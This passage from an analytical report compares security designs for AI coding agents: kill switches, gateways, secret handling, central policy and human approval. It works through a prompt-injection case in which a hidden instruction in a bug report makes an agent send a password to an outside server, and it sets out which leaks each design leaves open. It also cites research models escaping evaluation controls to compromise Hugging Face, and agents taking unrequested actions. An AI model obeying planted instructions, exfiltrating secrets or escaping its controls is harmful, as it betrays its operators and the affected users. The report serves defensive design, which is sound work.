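The design also has a kill switch that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its containers, cuts its network access and ends its sessions at the gateway. Podala Narasimha argues that revoking the identity and the gateway sessions is enough to stop the agent even if its container keeps running. That depends on how quickly other services enforce the revocation, because a cloud token issued earlier may keep working until it expires.

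OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* is about using agents to find and fix vulnerabilities. Agents list a company's systems, look for weaknesses, test suspected ones in a controlled environment, find the responsible owner and prepare a patch. After a person reviews the patch and someone with authority deploys it, the factory tests the deployed software again. For the date library, an agent would install the repaired package from the registry and try the original attack on it. This final test is valuable because a merged patch may never reach users, but OpenAI describes the integration that performs it as a proposal.

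A factory of this kind needs strong protection because it collects working evidence of unfixed weaknesses. The playbook gives one line each to isolated environments, policy enforcement and monitoring. It also cites OpenAI's own incident of July 2026, in which research models escaped their evaluation controls and used exposed credentials to compromise parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The playbook's success stories are about speed. At the finance company Ramp, for example, agents found and fixed about 100 issues in six days, and people reviewed the pull requests.

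GitLab's head of security also wants faster repairs. GitLab's *Securing the software factory at machine speed* (2026) reports that the company had published 317 vulnerabilities in its products by mid-September, compared with 181 in all of 2025. It proposes judging security teams by how much time passes between detecting a weakness and confirming its repair. This is a better measure than the number of scans, but it gives teams another reason to hurry their reviews.

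### Which work to give an agent

In their designs, companies and researchers mostly assume that agents will do the work. The joint government guidance, which the US National Security Agency announced on 30 April (NSA, 2026), begins with whether agents should do it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. In the date library, sorting issues fits that description, but publishing a release does not. Correcting date arithmetic is hard to classify because the change is small but many other programs depend on the arithmetic.

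For the tasks that remain, the agencies recommend making a central policy decision on every request and expanding agents' freedom only in steps. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a request to delete a log should require a person's approval. A July follow-up by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that monitoring may include ways to interrupt or halt agents.

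For the surrounding pipeline, the guidance refers readers to the Secure Software Development Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and to a NIST document on zero trust, in which a system verifies each request instead of trusting everything inside its own network. Both are general, so a team has to work out how to apply them to a coding agent. NIST's project on agent identity is more specific but still at the concept stage.

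### Nine designs side by side

| Design and kind | Scope | Who holds secrets | Where policy is enforced | Can agents edit the checks? | Where a stop acts | Testing reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows: running product, in preview | Agents in GitHub's pipelines | Model proxy, tool gateway, later write job | Compiler, firewall, gateway, write job | Projects can block edits with a list of protected files | Before staged writes reach the repository | No attack rates for its trust filter |
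| GitLab Security Standard: checklist, with products to match | Source code to release | Each task gets limited, short-lived credentials | The environment where agents run | No, checks must be independent of the author | Agents' activity and access | No measurements for its central policies |
| AWS framework: checklist, with product examples | Editor to deployment | Secrets manager; agent's tool settings | Editor checks, pipeline scans, protected branches | Some are repository files, so review must catch edits | The pipeline, after a failed scan or while approval is pending | None |
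| Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design: paper proposal, with sample rules | Agents that run clusters | Tool servers | Gateway, cluster interface, network, operating system | No write access to permission rules | The agent's identity, containers, network and sessions | Four attacks worked through on paper |
| OpenAI Defense Factory: checklist, with examples from companies | Finding and fixing vulnerabilities | Not specified | The system that assigns work | Not specified | Human review before deployment; no stop for agents | Company examples, no tests of controls |
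| Australian Signals Directorate guidance: checklist | Agents of all kinds | Short-lived credentials; no holder specified | A central decision on each request | No, and agents can't change their own privileges | During a task; permissions shrink after odd behaviour | None |
| ActiveSecHarness: prototype | Harness around coding agents | Kernel holds the token key; an agent that reads other secrets loses the network | Security kernel, at every tool call | No agent can rewrite the kernel | At the next tool call | 252 single calls and 24 five-step sequences, all written by the designers |
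| Five-Plane: paper proposal, with a working policy engine | Production agents of all kinds | The company's secrets manager | Central engine, through existing controls | Depends on who can change the engine's rules | Up to seven points in one agent's run | Speed and one replayed attack, on simulated agents |
| CNCF Secure Software Factory: paper design from 2022 | Software builds | No rule for agents | Admission controller | No rule for agents; relies on the repository's own review | Before the factory accepts a build or its output | None with agents |

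Several entries in the column on stopping, including the AWS framework's, describe gates, so a team that adopts one of those designs still needs a way to halt its agents. Podala Narasimha's kill switch stops the agent but not the merge queue, where the agent's earlier pull requests may be waiting.

Four of the publishers have something to sell. GitHub offers Agentic Workflows on its own pipeline service, and OpenAI sells models that could run a Defense Factory. AWS calls its framework independent of any tool but illustrates it with AWS products. GitLab has the most direct interest. In October GitLab (2026) described the separate tools that most organisations use as a "shadow software factory" and proposed its own single connected system as the remedy. GitLab's *Design your governed software factory* offers temporary sandboxes, agent accounts with the same limits as the user, and scans that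 hold a dangerous change for a named approver.

This advice may still be right despite the commercial interest behind it, because separate tools make it harder to trace a change. But a small project could get much of the benefit by keeping its accounts and logs consistent, without changing its platform.

### Counting the layers behind each threat

Podala Narasimha checks the Kubernetes design for gaps by listing ten threats and marking which layers act as primary or supporting controls against each one. The design has seven technical layers: identity, permissions, isolation, network, gateway, data and secrets, and detection. Governance, which covers approvals and budgets, is the eighth layer.

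For a threat t, let M(t) be all the layers that act against it and P(t) the primary ones among them. Let O be the controls that run outside the agent's process. The design covers the threat if

|M(t)| ≥ 2 and P(t) ∩ O ≠ ∅

At least two layers must act against each threat, and at least one primary control must keep working if an attacker takes over the agent. All ten threats meet both conditions. The method takes little effort and is good at finding gaps in the defences. For example, a threat fails both conditions if the only defence against it is an instruction in the agent's prompt.

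Passing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the layers may depend on the same component. The gateway acts against nine of the ten threats and is a primary control against six. For two of those six, tampered tools and forged messages between agents, it is the only primary control. One fault in the gateway would therefore weaken the defenses against most of the threats at once. Layers also add less protection when their failures are related. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the failures are unrelated, but 10% get through when one configuration mistake causes both to miss the same attacks.

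The paper's sample rules contain a mistake of this kind. In one worked attack, a false log entry leads the agent to try to shut down a payment service. The gateway should block the request, and if it fails, a rule at the cluster's control interface should. But the sample rule applies only to accounts in the agents' section of the cluster. In this design, the request comes from a tool server whose account is in a different section, so the rule would let it through. Podala Narasimha's list of components does call for rules that match both kinds of account, but a team that copied only the sample would think it had two layers of protection against this attack when it had only the gateway.

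Podala Narasimha reports no measurements but proposes a test that would catch such errors. Testers switch off the upper layers and see whether the lower one prevents the harm by itself. The date library's maintainers could run this test in a copy of their pipeline, for instance by disabling the firewall and checking that the agent still can't find anything worth stealing.

### One threat in three designs

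Suppose the report about 31 January contains a hidden instruction to find a password and send it to a stranger's server, and the fixing agent obeys. The table applies the two conditions to three designs. Neither AWS nor GitHub uses this method, so the classification of their controls is a judgement.

| | GitHub | AWS | Kubernetes design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary controls outside the agent | Model key and tool credentials stay out of the agent's container; the firewall blocks unknown addresses | Each connected tool has a limited credential | Tool servers keep the secrets; network rules block unknown addresses |
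| Supporting controls | Trust filter; check of proposed changes | A separate agent with few rights reads untrusted text; the editor and the pipeline scan code for secrets | Separate identities; gateway rules; detection |
| Meets both conditions? | Yes | Barely | Yes |
| What could still leak | A password left in the runner's home folder, through a permitted site that accepts uploads | Any secret the agent can read, sent straight from the programmer's machine | A password that the log tools failed to remove, through the model service |

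The AWS design does worst because its scanners, both in the editor and in the pipeline, examine code, not network traffic. They can find a password that the agent writes into a file, but not one that it sends directly to an outside server. None of the design's listed controls limits which addresses the agent can contact. The limited credential reduces what a thief can do but doesn't prevent the theft. A team could close most of this gap by running the agent in a sandbox with a list of permitted addresses.

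The ranking would change for a different threat. If the agent makes an honest mistake about leap years, firewalls and secret stores don't help, but AWS's written specification and second reviewer might. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that catching a subtly harmful pull request requires review, which infrastructure can't replace.

### Where the designs agree and conflict

The designs written for agents generally take permissions from something outside the model. They also tend to prevent any one session from combining the three things that serious harm usually requires: untrusted input, access to secrets or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or change something. Podala Narasimha takes this combination from Meta and the programmer Simon Willison. GitHub keeps most secrets away from the agent and restricts its network access. ActiveSecHarness lets an agent read a secret but then cuts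 off its network access.

The designs differ on how far to rely on models as checkers. The government agencies recommend filters for prompt injection and a second agent that compares each new task with policy before it starts. Podala Narasimha considers such filters good practice but no guarantee, and Hegelich and colleagues would not have models check individual tool calls at all. Much of the disagreement disappears if a model can object but can't approve, because a wrong objection delays work, while a wrong approval lets harm through. GitHub's model check works this way, since the fixed limits apply whatever the model decides. The agencies would also let several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions, which is safe only if those agents don't all miss the same problems.

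The designs also differ on whether a person must approve changes. In the Kubernetes design, an agent may open pull requests within its limits, but a person merges them. OpenAI's factory also requires human review before deployment. GitLab would let either an authorised person or an authorised workflow decide on a release. AWS leaves the merge decision to a person when it describes its AI reviewer, but elsewhere suggests that automated checks alone might be enough for many low-risk changes. Its reason, approval fatigue, is sensible, but a team following AWS would still have to decide which changes count as low-risk, and should keep that rule somewhere the agents can't edit.

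The remaining disagreement is over where to keep the rules. GitLab, Tallam and the government agencies favour central policy, while AWS and GitHub put many settings in the repository. One drawback of central policy is that an error in a rule affects every project. Podala Narasimha deliberately puts overlapping rules at both the gateway and the cluster, and accepts that the two sets may come to differ. The date library could reasonably keep its publishing rules in organisation settings and its list of permitted addresses in the repository, with two maintainers approving any change to the list.

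### Research that tests each defence separately

Better comparisons would need shared tests, which researchers have rarely run. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the boundary between an agent and the machine it runs on. Five propose ways to isolate agents, and six propose ways to control their permissions. None of the 11 compares the two approaches on a shared set of attacks. A project choosing between them therefore can't learn from these papers which would stop more attacks, or how much it would gain from using both.

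Rashidi also found that researchers usually test a defence against attacks they wrote themselves, as Hegelich and colleagues did. Results can differ greatly on rules written by working teams. One study in the review examined 1,709 deny lists (lists of forbidden commands) from public projects and found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of gap. The government guidance suggests deny lists as one possible constraint. On this evidence, they are useful against accidents, but a list of permitted commands is a much better boundary.

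Scope creep is another gap, because an agent may have permission for every step of work that nobody requested. In a study that Rashidi cites, Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated the authorised scope and in 17.1% when it did not. This supports AWS's advice to write down what must not change, which takes little effort. It also suggests that the agent relied more on the stated scope than on its own judgement of the task's limits, so a project should also check which files changed.

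Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, and the review reports gaps where Rashidi did not find comparisons or citations. Rashidi confirmed each paper's title, authors and main claim against its abstract page but did not repeat any experiments.

The review found that all the permission systems it covers depend on whoever writes the policy getting it right, which matters to anyone who adopts a published design. None of the papers measures how often people get it wrong. The sample rule in the Kubernetes paper shows how easily that can happen, because the cluster would have enforced it on the wrong accounts.
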